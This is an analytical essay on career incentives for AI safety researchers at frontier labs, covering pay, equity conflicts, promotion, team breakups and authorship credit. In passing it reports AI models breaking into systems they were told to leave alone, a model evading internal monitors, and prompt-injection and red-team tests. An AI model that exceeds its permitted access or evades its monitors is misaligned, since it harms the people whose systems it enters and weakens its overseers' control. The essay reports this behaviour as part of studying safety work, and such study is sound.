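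Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told staff that the company was reviewing its pay but that he wouldn't keep some people at the expense of fairness to others. One way to keep such a promise is to pay people at the same level about the same, whatever rivals offer them. Anthropic mentions internal levels in its job advertisements, but only in connection with the years of experience it requires, and it doesn't state there that level determines pay.

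Paying strictly by level would guarantee safety staff equal pay only if every team used the same scale and had the same chance of reaching the higher levels. Anthropic's advertised pay range for alignment ends at $500,000, where its range for reinforcement learning begins. If the company uses one scale for everyone, it would have to be recruiting reinforcement learning engineers at higher levels. Alignment researchers would then earn less because of their lower level, even though pay within each level was equal.

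The evidence therefore points to a gap in ordinary advertised salaries at Anthropic since the spring of 2026, and a small, inconsistent one at OpenAI. There may well also be a gap among the highest-paid staff, where a few offers could outweigh everything in the table, but nobody has published the recipients' fields alongside the amounts. The biggest uncertainty is equity, because the salary gap at Anthropic overstates the difference in total pay if safety staff receive larger grants than their colleagues and understates it if they receive smaller ones.

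### How equity can work against caution

Equity also creates a conflict of interest for safety researchers. Those who hold shares make money when the company becomes more valuable, and may lose money by recommending that it delay a product. The conflict would be sharper for them than for capabilities staff with identical shares, because a safety researcher's job includes finding reasons not to release a model.

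Companies grant shares to give employees a financial interest in the business. OpenAI's *Compensation Analyst, Equity & Executive Compensation* refers to equity frameworks that "align our people with OpenAI's long-term success". The gains can be large. In August 2025 OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would raise its valuation from $300 billion to $500 billion. If no new shares were issued, a holding worth $3 million at the old valuation would be worth $5 million at the new one.

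Suppose that a safety researcher with $5 million in shares finds a flaw in a new model and considers recommending a three-month delay. The expected change in the value of the shares is

S × (pL − d)

where S is the value of the researcher's shares, d is the fraction of the company's valuation that the delay would cost, p is the chance that the delay prevents a serious incident, and L is the fraction of the valuation that such an incident would destroy. If the delay would cost 2% and an incident 30%, the researcher gains financially from the delay only if p is above about 6.7%. At a p of 3%, the researcher expects to lose $55,000.

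Shareholders as a whole face the same calculation. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the delay costs them $20 billion and saves them an expected $9 billion. Suppose the incident would also do $1 trillion of damage to people outside the company, and the company would never have to pay for it. The delay prevents an expected $30 billion of that damage, so it is worthwhile for society, but the researcher still loses $55,000. Equity gives the researcher the same interest in safety as shareholders have, and that interest leaves out most of the harm to everyone else.

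The problem remains even when the danger is extreme. A company can't lose more than its entire value, so a delay that removed a 1% chance of total ruin would still cost this researcher an expected $50,000. Anyone who believed that a release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe would have better reasons than money to object. The numbers are invented, and the calculation shows only the direction of the financial incentive.

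The strength of this incentive depends on whether the valuation recovers and when the employee sells. If the delay merely postpones revenue and the valuation soon recovers, an employee who keeps the shares for years loses little, but one who plans to sell next month could lose the full 2%. This makes the incentive a particular concern before a stock-market listing, when employees may be planning to sell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October 2026 at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was targeting more than $1 trillion.

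A delay that costs one researcher $100,000 in share value also costs 1,000 colleagues with similar holdings a total of $100 million. A safety researcher who is indifferent to money may still find it unpleasant to recommend the delay.

Equity probably has less effect on daily work, because one person's effort hardly changes the valuation of a company with thousands of employees. But the decision to release or delay a major model can change the valuation by itself, so the conflict of interest is most serious for the few people whose recommendation could determine that decision.

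Some safety work raises a lab's valuation. An engineer who builds a safeguard in time for a launch helps both the public and the shareholders. Curi also quotes an OpenAI investor who believes AI chief executives must prioritize safety to keep their best researchers. Equity thus encourages staff to do safety work that makes a release possible, and discourages them from recommending that the lab stop one.

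Donating equity doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic offers to match some employees' equity donations. A researcher who intends to donate every share to AI safety charities would still have more to give if the valuation rose, and might find it easier to justify a risky release for that reason.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Vesting adds a second pressure, because an employee who resigns in protest loses any unvested equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train models. Axios reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that its shares begin to vest only after six. Coxon said he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

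The forfeited shares make his warning more credible, since he would have been richer if he had waited two months and said nothing. He still owns equity in OpenAI. A warning that slowed the whole industry could reduce the value of that equity, while one that hurt only Anthropic might conceivably increase it. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting later.

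Coxon worked on pretraining, so his case shows that a capabilities researcher can give up unvested equity over safety, but not how often such equity keeps people from leaving. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. They may have waited for the money, or they may have taken years to become worried enough to leave. The most sought-after researchers can avoid much of the pressure to wait for shares to vest. Curi reports that their perks include favorable vesting schedules, and that these and their scarcity strengthen their position against executives.

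Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, responded to Coxon's resignation in a public thread. Writing in a personal capacity, he said companies keep building dangerous technology because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that more senior employees are more concerned about the danger. These comments are about companies' decisions rather than how shares affect a particular employee's judgment, but equity connects the two by passing some of the company's commercial pressure on to its staff.

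Marks and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, made their statements while employed there and only weeks before the planned listing. If they own Anthropic shares, as seems likely, they were risking their own money. Holding equity evidently doesn't stop everyone from speaking out. But neither was asking Anthropic to hold back a particular model, which is when a safety researcher's duty conflicts most directly with their financial interest.

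## Levels, promotion criteria and management posts

Differences in level may explain much of the gap between the salaries Anthropic advertises for alignment and for reinforcement learning. In a podcast quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025), chief executive Dario Amodei said the company assigns each recruit to one of "a series of levels" and refuses to negotiate the assignment. He was explaining why he wouldn't raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers, so level presumably determines most of a person's salary. He didn't describe how employees earn promotion after they join.

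### Google's ratings and promotions

Google appears to have published more about its review and promotion system than OpenAI or Anthropic has. The system, called Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD), dates from May 2022. Google describes a yearly cycle in which employees and managers agree on expectations and hold check-ins, including one about career development. Managers rate performance once a year, and promotions happen twice a year. Fortune (2022) reported that some employees had demanded an end to the earlier twice-yearly reviews. The five ratings all describe a person's impact, and Google expects most people to get the middle one, "significant impact". Google doesn't list the criteria for promotion.

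Most of the detail comes from leaks. Under the 2022 rules, Google expected 22% of employees to get one of the top two ratings, down from 27%, according to Recruiting News Network. The highest rating, "transformative impact", required a person to have "achieved the near-impossible". The Information reported that Google asked managers to judge staff by their "impact for the business" and place 6% of them, about 10,000 people, in the lowest group, up from 2%.

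In a memo quoted by HR Grapevine (2025), John Casey, Google's vice-president in charge of pay, has since told staff that more of them could get the second-highest rating from 2026. More of the budget for bonuses and equity would then go to the highest performers, and less to low and middling ones. A safety researcher whose work is hard to measure might have evidence for only a middling rating, and would then earn less under the new rules for the same work.

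Google deliberately keeps promotion decisions separate from the ratings, according to Taro, a career-advice site for engineers. The manager asks colleagues for feedback, so Taro advises employees to tell their manager which colleagues know their work well. Managers then compare people at the same level, a step known as calibration. Engineers usually start at level 3, and level 6 is the first "staff" level. Built In, a recruitment site, reports that calibration for promotions to level 6 and above became stricter in 2023, and that rising that far often takes broad, visible impact and good timing around reorganizations. Neither site is an official Google source, but their accounts are compatible with Google's own.

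Google DeepMind probably uses much of this system. Jobs Radar lists a vacancy there for a Staff Research Engineer, which is one of Google's rank names, and Google DeepMind's *Careers* page announces that its vacancies are moving to Google's careers site. A research lab may still weigh a published discovery differently than a team that maintains an email service would. The staff rank also suggests a dual ladder, in which technical experts can reach the same rank and pay as managers without managing anyone. On such a ladder, a safety researcher could be promoted even if no management post were free.

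### One title for everybody

OpenAI and Anthropic give most of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained in 2023 that the company didn't want to sort people into researchers and engineers, according to 1001rss' *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. Anthropic tells applicants that engineers have as much say in its direction as anyone else.

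Very senior people can hold the title of member of technical staff. Mike Krieger, a cofounder of Instagram, took it when he stepped down as Anthropic's chief product officer. Simplify's *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?* says that people with the title still have different levels. It is a job board's blog post and so a weak source, but Amodei's account supports it for Anthropic. Neither company appears to publish what its levels require.

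A shared title could particularly disadvantage safety staff, because a tester may have to persuade a product team of strangers to postpone a launch, while a pretraining engineer works mostly with people who already know the engineer's ability. *Whither Titlelage?*, an essay by a former employee of OpenAI and Meta, argues that people in large companies need a way to decide which strangers' opinions to take seriously, and that titles can provide one if the company awards them strictly. Many people at OpenAI are strangers to one another. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) recounts that Calvin French-Owen worked there for just over a year while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, and was by then among the 30% with the longest service.

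Safety staff who have the same title as the people they have to convince do not look junior to them. Rapid growth also creates senior posts, but whether safety staff get their share depends on how well they can make a case for promotion.

### Two promotion cases

Suppose a lab judges candidates on impact, scope and colleagues' support, much as Google seems to. One candidate, an engineer, rewrote part of the training code so that each step takes 8% less time. On a training run that would have cost $100 million in computing, the change saves about $8 million.

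The other candidate is a tester who gave a new model the chance to break into computers it had been told to leave alone. The model broke in during 12% of trials. The company postponed the launch by three weeks and retrained the model, which reduced the rate to 1%. The delay cost $30 million in revenue. All these figures are invented.

| Criterion | Engineer's evidence | Tester's evidence |
|---|---|---|
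| Impact | Step times before and after the change, and the $8 million saved | Break-in rates before and after retraining, but no record of any harm avoided, and a known cost of $30 million |
| Scope | Every later run that uses the new code | One model, unless the company makes the test a condition of release |
| Colleagues' support | Researchers who got their results sooner | Safety colleagues and the people who retrained the model, but perhaps not the product team that missed its deadline |

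Reviewers can question the engineer's case because a colleague may have had the idea, or somebody else might have found the same saving a month later. These doubts make the contribution look smaller, but they rarely suggest that the work did more harm than good.

Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether the tester's work gained or lost the company money. Suppose that the delay cost $30 million, that an incident would have cost $500 million, and that retraining removed the danger. A reviewer who thinks the original model had a 10% chance of causing the incident will credit the test with $50 million, for a net gain of $20 million. A reviewer who puts the chance at 4% will credit it with $20 million, for a net loss of $10 million. The test breaks even at 6%. No record can settle the disagreement, because the company never released the original model. Counting harm to people outside the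 company would strengthen the tester's case, but a review of "impact for the business" might leave that out.

The tester can improve the odds by asking a colleague in another team to reproduce the result, and by running older tests on the same model to show that they missed the flaw. Getting the test adopted for every release would help most, because other teams would then rely on it, giving the tester the kind of scope the engineer has from the start.

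However, a lab that promotes people for visible impact could end up rewarding testers for finding problems late. If the tester had found the flaw during training, the company might have fixed it without a launch delay for the product team to complain about or reviewers to remember. Repenning and Sterman described the same problem at the car company, where people advanced their careers through last-minute rescues while early prevention went unnoticed.

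### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Two interview studies describe how technology companies treated people in roughly the tester's position. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations in late 2019, all of whom worked on responsible AI, a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair and their makers accountable. The researchers recruited them through personal referrals and excluded anyone whose job was purely research. Of the 26, 21 were based in the United States.

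Eleven of the 26 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. Some had investigated possible bias in models close to deployment, at some risk to their careers. In several companies, management created a full-time team only after volunteers had produced results.

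Measuring their work was among the interviewees' biggest difficulties. Most had no metric that captured what they achieved, and those in product teams often had to express it in clicks, new users or lost customers. Employers most commonly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Some companies also rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them, which would count against a tester whose best advice was to drop a feature. A few interviewees had better experiences at companies that treated responsible AI as an official part of the job, or rewarded people for teaching colleagues about it and for taking risks in the public interest.

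Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, after approaching more than 150. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Most of the 25 were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning outside responsible AI. The ethics staff generally found their colleagues friendly but had trouble getting anyone to act on their advice, which Ali and colleagues traced to product launches, metrics and reorganizations.

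Product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted advice that threatened a launch date. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Companies set a main target, such as revenue or monthly users, and judged people on their contribution to it. One doctoral student had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to reduce harm, and he never saw anyone prove this.

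The same intern had three bosses in three months. Such turnover would hurt anyone's chances of promotion, since a promotion case needs a manager who saw the work and colleagues who can vouch for it. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics staff suffered more than most from these changes because they had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships to get things done. Few people may have known about their work to begin with. Only one of the six product managers at large companies who replied to the researchers had heard of an ethics or responsible-AI team at their company.

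Some interviewees made more progress when they presented ethics as product quality. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams build a better product. This probably won her more cooperation, but a reviewer might then credit any improvement to the product team. Anthropic's reward-model scientists are in a similar position, in that their work can be rewarded as capabilities work regardless of its effect on safety.

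Ali and colleagues conclude that promotions depended on meeting launch dates and improving metrics, which gave people a reason to skip checks that could delay a product. They inferred this from interviews and had no promotion records. Neither study compared ethics staff with similar colleagues in other jobs. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk, although the confidentiality agreements could have kept some of the worst cases from being reported.

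Both studies predate the current form of today's frontier labs, and they largely concern ethics teams that joined companies with established products. The finding about volunteers probably doesn't carry over, because labs now hire people specifically for safety work. But launch deadlines are at least as pressing as in 2022, and labs reorganize often.

### Narrower jobs, smaller teams

Labs increasingly divide safety work into specialties. OpenAI advertises separate jobs in alignment, interpretability, agent safety, pretraining safety and frontier risk mitigations. Openings elsewhere range from building the software that runs safety tests to red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. This specialization should make good work easier to recognize, because a manager can compare an interpretability researcher with other interpretability researchers. Career-concerns theory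 also predicts that specialists have stronger incentives than people with several missions.

The drawback is that a small specialty has few senior posts. A researcher in a team of four has one management post above them in their own field, and may wait years for it. *Google Cuts 35% Of Small-Team Managers In Efficiency Push* (Gill, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Google cut 35% of the managers who oversaw teams of fewer than three people, and that it wants managers, directors and vice-presidents to make up a smaller share of its staff. The cuts weren't aimed at safety, but they remove the posts in which people first learn to manage, and any field made up of very small teams would lose the most.

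### When a company breaks up a safety team

Suppose a safety team of 40 has a head and five group leads. If the company spreads the team's members over eight product teams that already have managers, all six management posts disappear. They can still compete to lead their new teams, but their reviewers will probably judge them mainly on the product.

OpenAI has broken up safety teams more than once. In 2023 it set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. That July it moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, to a job on AI reasoning. Lilian Weng, its vice-president for safety, left in November.

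OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. The company disbanded it in the summer of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Shortly before, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and tools. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, and Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead, also left around that time.

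Some turnover among OpenAI's safety heads was likely whatever the company thought of safety, because people leave OpenAI from every kind of job. Burleigh gives a retention rate of 67% for OpenAI staff hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind. An ambitious researcher could still reasonably conclude that a senior safety post at OpenAI doesn't last. The disbanding of whole teams is stronger evidence for this than the departure of their heads, because it removes the post a successor could have been promoted to.

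xAI probably did not have much of a career ladder for safety staff. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026 (Nolan 2026, *X-odus*). His dual role gave safety a place at the top of the company but left it without a dedicated leader. Two former employees complained to The Verge about the company's approach to safety, and one claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up execution.

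Both critics were anonymous and had left the company, so their claims need other evidence to support them. Ba's departure shows little about safety careers in particular, because Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, had left the day before, and half of the company's 12 founders were gone by then.

### Dispersed or diminished

When OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in 2024, it described the move as a way to integrate the team's members more deeply into the company's research. A good argument for integration is that a safety specialist who works with the pretraining team can notice a problem months before an outside reviewer would, when it is still easy to fix. When Rakova and colleagues asked responsible-AI staff to describe an ideal future, many imagined something similar, with every product team sharing responsibility for the work.

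They also wanted safeguards that dispersal alone doesn't provide. Most hoped for compulsory reviews before a company released new features. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held afterward, several groups called for the power to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule the veto. Without that power, an embedded specialist who objects to their own team's launch must then ask that team's manager for a promotion. OpenAI also gave a different explanation in 2026, calling the staff cuts part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock-market listing, after Altman had asked employees to concentrate on ChatGPT. Streamlining is more naturally a reason to do less of something than to spread it across teams.

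OpenAI's existing records could largely settle whether dispersing the team strengthened safety or was simply a cutback. If it strengthened safety, about as many people should still work mainly on preparedness a year later, and some of them should rank as high as the old team's leaders did. They should also be promoted as often as colleagues at the same level in their new teams, and their warnings should still delay or change some releases. If it was a cutback, the former members will have drifted into product work or left. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, so comparing the team's former members with the people who built Sora could separate the effects of streamlining from any particular neglect of safety.

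Outsiders can check some of this from public career profiles, which show who left and what they did next. They can't learn much from the profiles about those who stayed, because nearly everyone has the title "member of technical staff".

Anthropic, which Leike joined after resigning from OpenAI, offers a partial contrast. Evan Hubinger was leading a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment methods in early 2024, and by September 2026 he was the company's alignment science lead. Samuel Marks leads its Cognitive Oversight team. So Anthropic has management posts in safety research, and at least one person appears to have moved up from one to a larger role. These examples are better evidence of a career path than a job advertisement, but they involve a few prominent people at a company that grew very quickly, where capabilities researchers presumably rose too. They also don't show whether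 an alignment researcher who manages nobody can reach the levels at which Anthropic hires its reinforcement learning engineers.

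## Authorship credit and public recognition in model releases

Nearly everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic has the same job title, so outsiders learn who built a model mainly from the credits a company publishes with it. In many sciences, the person who did most of the work comes first on a paper and the head of the laboratory comes last. That convention doesn't work for a model that hundreds or thousands of people built. Some companies list everyone in alphabetical or random order, while others group the names under headings such as research and safety. A system card may name no authors, and a launch announcement may name only customers.

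### Who gets named

The comparison below counts people as safety contributors if the company listed them under a heading about safety, red teaming or preparedness (OpenAI's word for assessing catastrophic risks). It covers the leads listed for Google's first Gemini model in *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's 2024 credits for its reasoning model o1, and Google's 2025 contributor list for Gemini 2.5. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the relevant OpenAI documents are the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a summary called *Safety overview* (2026), and the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

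| Document | Safety contributors | Heading and position | Safety leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 report (2023) | One among the named leads | "Safety", 15th of 34 leads | 1 |
| o1 credits (2024) | 70 people | "Reasoning Technical Safety", after all the research and management headings | 8 "o1 Safety Leads", and 7 more people under "Safety Leadership" |
| Gemini 2.5 list (2025) | Present, but unmarked | No headings | None marked, in any field |
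| GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) | No contributor list at the beginning or end | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra safety overview (2026) | No names | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra launch post (2026) | No OpenAI contributors | None | None |

The first Gemini model had one safety lead, Jilin Chen. A single lead doesn't imply that safety had low status, because instruction tuning and product also had one each, though infrastructure had four and operations had five. Chen's 15th place in the list of leads is hardly a ranking either, because the list runs roughly from text and vision to operations.

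OpenAI's credits for o1 gave safety staff much more space. They list 236 people, counting each person once, and 70 of them (30%) have a safety credit. Seven of the 14 headings are for safety, but all seven come in the second half, after 186 entries for research and management.

OpenAI also graded researchers more finely than safety staff. It divided most of the researchers into 21 foundational contributors, 47 core contributors and 93 contributors, which shows roughly who contributed most. Apart from the leads, it grouped safety staff only by function, so an outsider can't tell whether one of the 17 people under "Preparedness Evaluations" designed the tests or briefly helped to run them.

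Seventeen people have credits in both halves, including four of the eight safety leads. None is a foundational contributor. Three are core contributors (6% of that group), 11 are ordinary contributors (12%), and the other three have research credits only as leaders. The difference between the groups is small enough to be chance, and there is also an innocent explanation, because nobody can test a new training method until somebody has invented it. There are also 17 safety infrastructure engineers, who stand out more because none of them has a research credit.

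### Three thousand names in random order

Google credited more than 3,000 people for Gemini 2.5 without listing their roles. The list includes Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna and Mary Phuong, who have written together about testing models for stealth, but nothing in it connects them with safety. Jilin Chen is listed without the title of safety lead, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is also listed without a title.

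The Gemini 2.5 technical report lists its contributors in an order that Google describes as random. The list treats safety and capabilities staff equally, because it shows outsiders only that each person took part. The order can't be entirely random, because the initials of the first 43 first names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". This has a small effect on credit, since researchers usually cite a paper by its first author. Gheorghe Comanici may be listed first here because his first name begins with G.

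Frequent releases may also make full credits hard to keep up. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists more than a dozen Gemini cards dated 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model. An engineer who maintains shared training code could have a claim to credit on nearly all of them.

### Unsigned documents

The Astra launch post names several outsiders but none of the people who trained Astra. OpenAI quotes people at the law-software company Harvey, the trading firm Jane Street and several other organizations. It also credits the mathematician Julia Stadlmann with proving that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, then announces a better bound, 186, which it says Astra helped establish.

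OpenAI published o1's credits on a separate page and could do the same for Astra. If it has stopped publishing credits, a plausible reason is that rivals could use a list of a model's 21 foundational contributors to decide whom to recruit. Meta recruited four senior OpenAI researchers the year after the o1 credits appeared. This concern would be weaker for safety staff if rivals were less eager to hire them, but omitting only the capabilities staff would look odd.

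Some of the work behind the unsigned card must have taken considerable skill. In one test, OpenAI sent 500 simulated emails to an AI assistant built on Astra. Of these, 166 tried to trick it into actions such as disclosing private information or diverting a payment. OpenAI ran the test 100 times and recorded no successes among the 16,600 attacks. A manager could easily cite that result in a promotion case, but a future employer reading the card could not tell who did the work.

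Unsigned system cards also leave testers unable to withdraw their names if they think a card makes a model sound too safe. Scientists who disagree with the conclusions of a paper they co-wrote can normally do this, and readers may notice.

### What a name is worth to an outsider

Holmstrom's career-concerns model can give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. In that model, a good result raises employers' estimate of one worker's ability. Suppose instead that a result is the sum of n people's abilities plus luck, and that outsiders know the names but not who did what. If the result is one standard deviation better than expected, the estimate of each person's ability rises by

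v ÷ √(nv + s)

where v is the variance of ability and s is the variance of luck. The table uses the same invented variances as the worked example for pay: 1 for ability, 0.25 for luck in capabilities work and 4 for luck in safety work. The rise is in standard deviations of ability.

| Credit | People who share it | Variance of luck | Rise in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole credit for a capabilities result | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
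| Safety paper with three authors | 3 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Capabilities result shared by 21 people, as with o1's foundational contributors | 21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Capabilities result shared by 236 people, as if o1's credits had no headings | 236 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Capabilities result shared by 3,000 people, as with Gemini 2.5 | 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The safety paper helps its authors more than any of the shared credits helps theirs, even though luck has 16 times the variance, because its short author list more than makes up for the noise. This partly reverses the disadvantage safety researchers have when each person's results are visible separately.

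The calculation leaves out how many people read each publication. Thousands of people read about a new frontier model, while a safety paper may have 50 readers. The calculation also assumes that outsiders rely on the published names, but a recruiter can ask a friend at the company who really did the work, so a pretraining engineer with a strong private reputation may not need public credit.

### How secrecy changes the value of a safety paper

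According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. Their communications staff could object to a paper because it might help a competitor. That reason applies most obviously to capabilities research, such as a cheaper way to train a model. If a lab keeps its best training methods secret, their inventors get no public credit for them, and safety papers become one of the surest ways to build a scientific reputation while working there.

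The references in the Astra system card provide some evidence for this. They cover 13 works and list up to six authors for each. The listed authors include eight of the 70 people with a safety credit for o1 (assuming the "Steph Lin" of 2024 is the Stephanie Lin of 2026), but only one of the 166 people whose o1 credits were all outside safety. Eric Wallace, one of the o1 safety leads, is the first author of a 2026 paper on GPT-Red, a program that OpenAI uses to attack its own models. Melody Guan, who had both a research and a safety credit for o1, is the first author of *Monitoring Monitorability*.

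Those proportions, 11% and less than 1%, exaggerate the difference in how much the two groups publish. A system card is about safety, so it cites safety papers, and a document about pretraining might cite different people. Still, the card describes how OpenAI trained Astra only in general terms, and none of the 13 works is a paper on the methods that made the model more capable. Someone reading it to learn who is good at this work will find the names of safety researchers.

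Companies also have reasons to block safety papers. Transformer reported that communications staff worried about research that could alarm the public. A former OpenAI employee, who requested anonymity for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances rather than scientific merit. He said the process affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wanted to spend months on a paper the company wouldn't release.

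In the invented example, the three-author paper raises each author's estimated ability by 0.38, and the 236-person credit raises each contributor's by 0.07. A researcher who cared only about this rise would choose the paper over the 236-person credit if the paper had more than about a one-in-six chance of getting through review, and over joining the 21 foundational contributors if it had at least a 57% chance. So if the company publishes a prominent capabilities credit, strict review matters most to the strongest researchers, who have a realistic chance of receiving one.

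Review is probably stricter for a paper showing that the company's latest model evades a monitor than for one on a new way to monitor models, which makes the company look careful. OpenAI does publish some unflattering results. Near the top of the Astra card, it reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to do so. But because the card is unsigned, the people who established this get no public credit that they could show a future employer.

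### Which safety specialties publish

Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for titles with safety-related terms. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They put each of the 80 papers in the category that fit best, judging mainly by title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

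| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 |
| Model organisms (small demonstrations of misbehavior) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
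| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The first two categories account for 50 of the 80 papers. The largest category includes RLHF and its successors, which also make models more useful, so some of the public credit for safety research in those years went to work that labs had commercial reasons to support anyway. A researcher who wanted public recognition for work more distinct from capabilities would have done better in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could teach attackers to defeat a safeguard.

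These paper counts don't measure individual researchers' careers. If human feedback had ten times as many researchers as interpretability, each human feedback researcher would have had a much smaller chance of being first author. Delaney and colleagues also didn't count capabilities papers, so their figures can't show whether safety researchers publish more than capabilities researchers. They excluded research that companies released in other forms, such as blog posts, so a researcher might gain a reputation by explaining a discovery in a widely read post without adding to the count.

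The popular subjects have changed since 2024. Three works in the Astra card's references concern the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Delaney and colleagues had no category for it. OpenAI relies on reading the chain of thought to catch misbehavior, so safety researchers who study it can do work that is both useful to the company and publishable. The same is true of GPT-Red, even though it concerns attacks. OpenAI used the program to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks and malicious instructions, and its inventors could publish a paper about it under their own names.

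### Famous outside, dismissed inside

One of those three works is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper whose first two authors are Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Its other authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known academics in AI. The paper describes the ability to read a model's reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Nathan Calvin, whom the newsletter thezvi quotes, called it "extremely influential".

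In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, claiming they had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization, and OpenAI said there had been other misconduct too. The three said they believed the company had dismissed them for advocating safety and that its stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI denied this and said it strongly agreed with the recommendations they made on leaving, including one to keep its models' reasoning readable.

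Outsiders can't settle who is right without the company's evidence. Either way, a prominent paper that OpenAI had recently cited did not protect its lead authors' jobs, though it may have helped them afterwards. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. The newsletter's author, who is also sympathetic to them, attributes this largely to OpenAI's record. An unknown safeguards engineer in the same position might have found it much harder to get a hearing.

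### Prizes and other honours

Conference juries can't give awards to training methods that labs keep secret, so this secrecy should improve the chances of safety researchers who publish. It doesn't help safeguards engineers, whose work is usually as secret as pretraining.

Capabilities-minded researchers can win the highest honours when their employer lets them publish. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the biochemist David Baker. Hassabis and Jumper won their share for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold isn't a general-purpose model, so it is neither capabilities nor safety work in the usual sense, but it shows that a spectacular and easily checked result can earn this kind of recognition. The closest equivalent for a safety researcher would be preventing a catastrophe, which is much harder to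 prove to a prize committee.

Honours of this kind also go to very few people. They may attract a student to a field, but a researcher choosing between two teams is more likely to think about the next promotion.

### Does public credit lead to promotion?

No lab appears to publish evidence linking its staff's publications to their promotions. Contributor lists can mislead here because they often reflect rank that people already had. OpenAI presumably listed Lilian Weng and Johannes Heidecke under "Safety Leadership" for o1 because they were already leaders. Both have since left the company, so the listing did not secure their positions.

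For a researcher without a leadership post, a paper could help in a promotion review by establishing who did the work, and it could help more if other teams use the result. The GPT-Red paper's first author can point to a public document with his name on it and to several tests in the Astra card that depend on the program. The tests would probably matter more than the paper to a reviewer who judges business impact, but the paper connects them to him.

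Public credit probably matters more when someone changes employers. When Anthropic sets a recruit's level, it can't look up what they did inside OpenAI. A paper or a listing under a heading such as "o1 Safety Leads" is among the few pieces of evidence that don't come from the candidate or their friends. An alignment researcher with three good papers might therefore enter at a higher level than an equally able safeguards engineer with none. Pretraining engineers could face the same difficulty, but interviewers can test their skills on problems with known answers, and several companies urgently want those skills.

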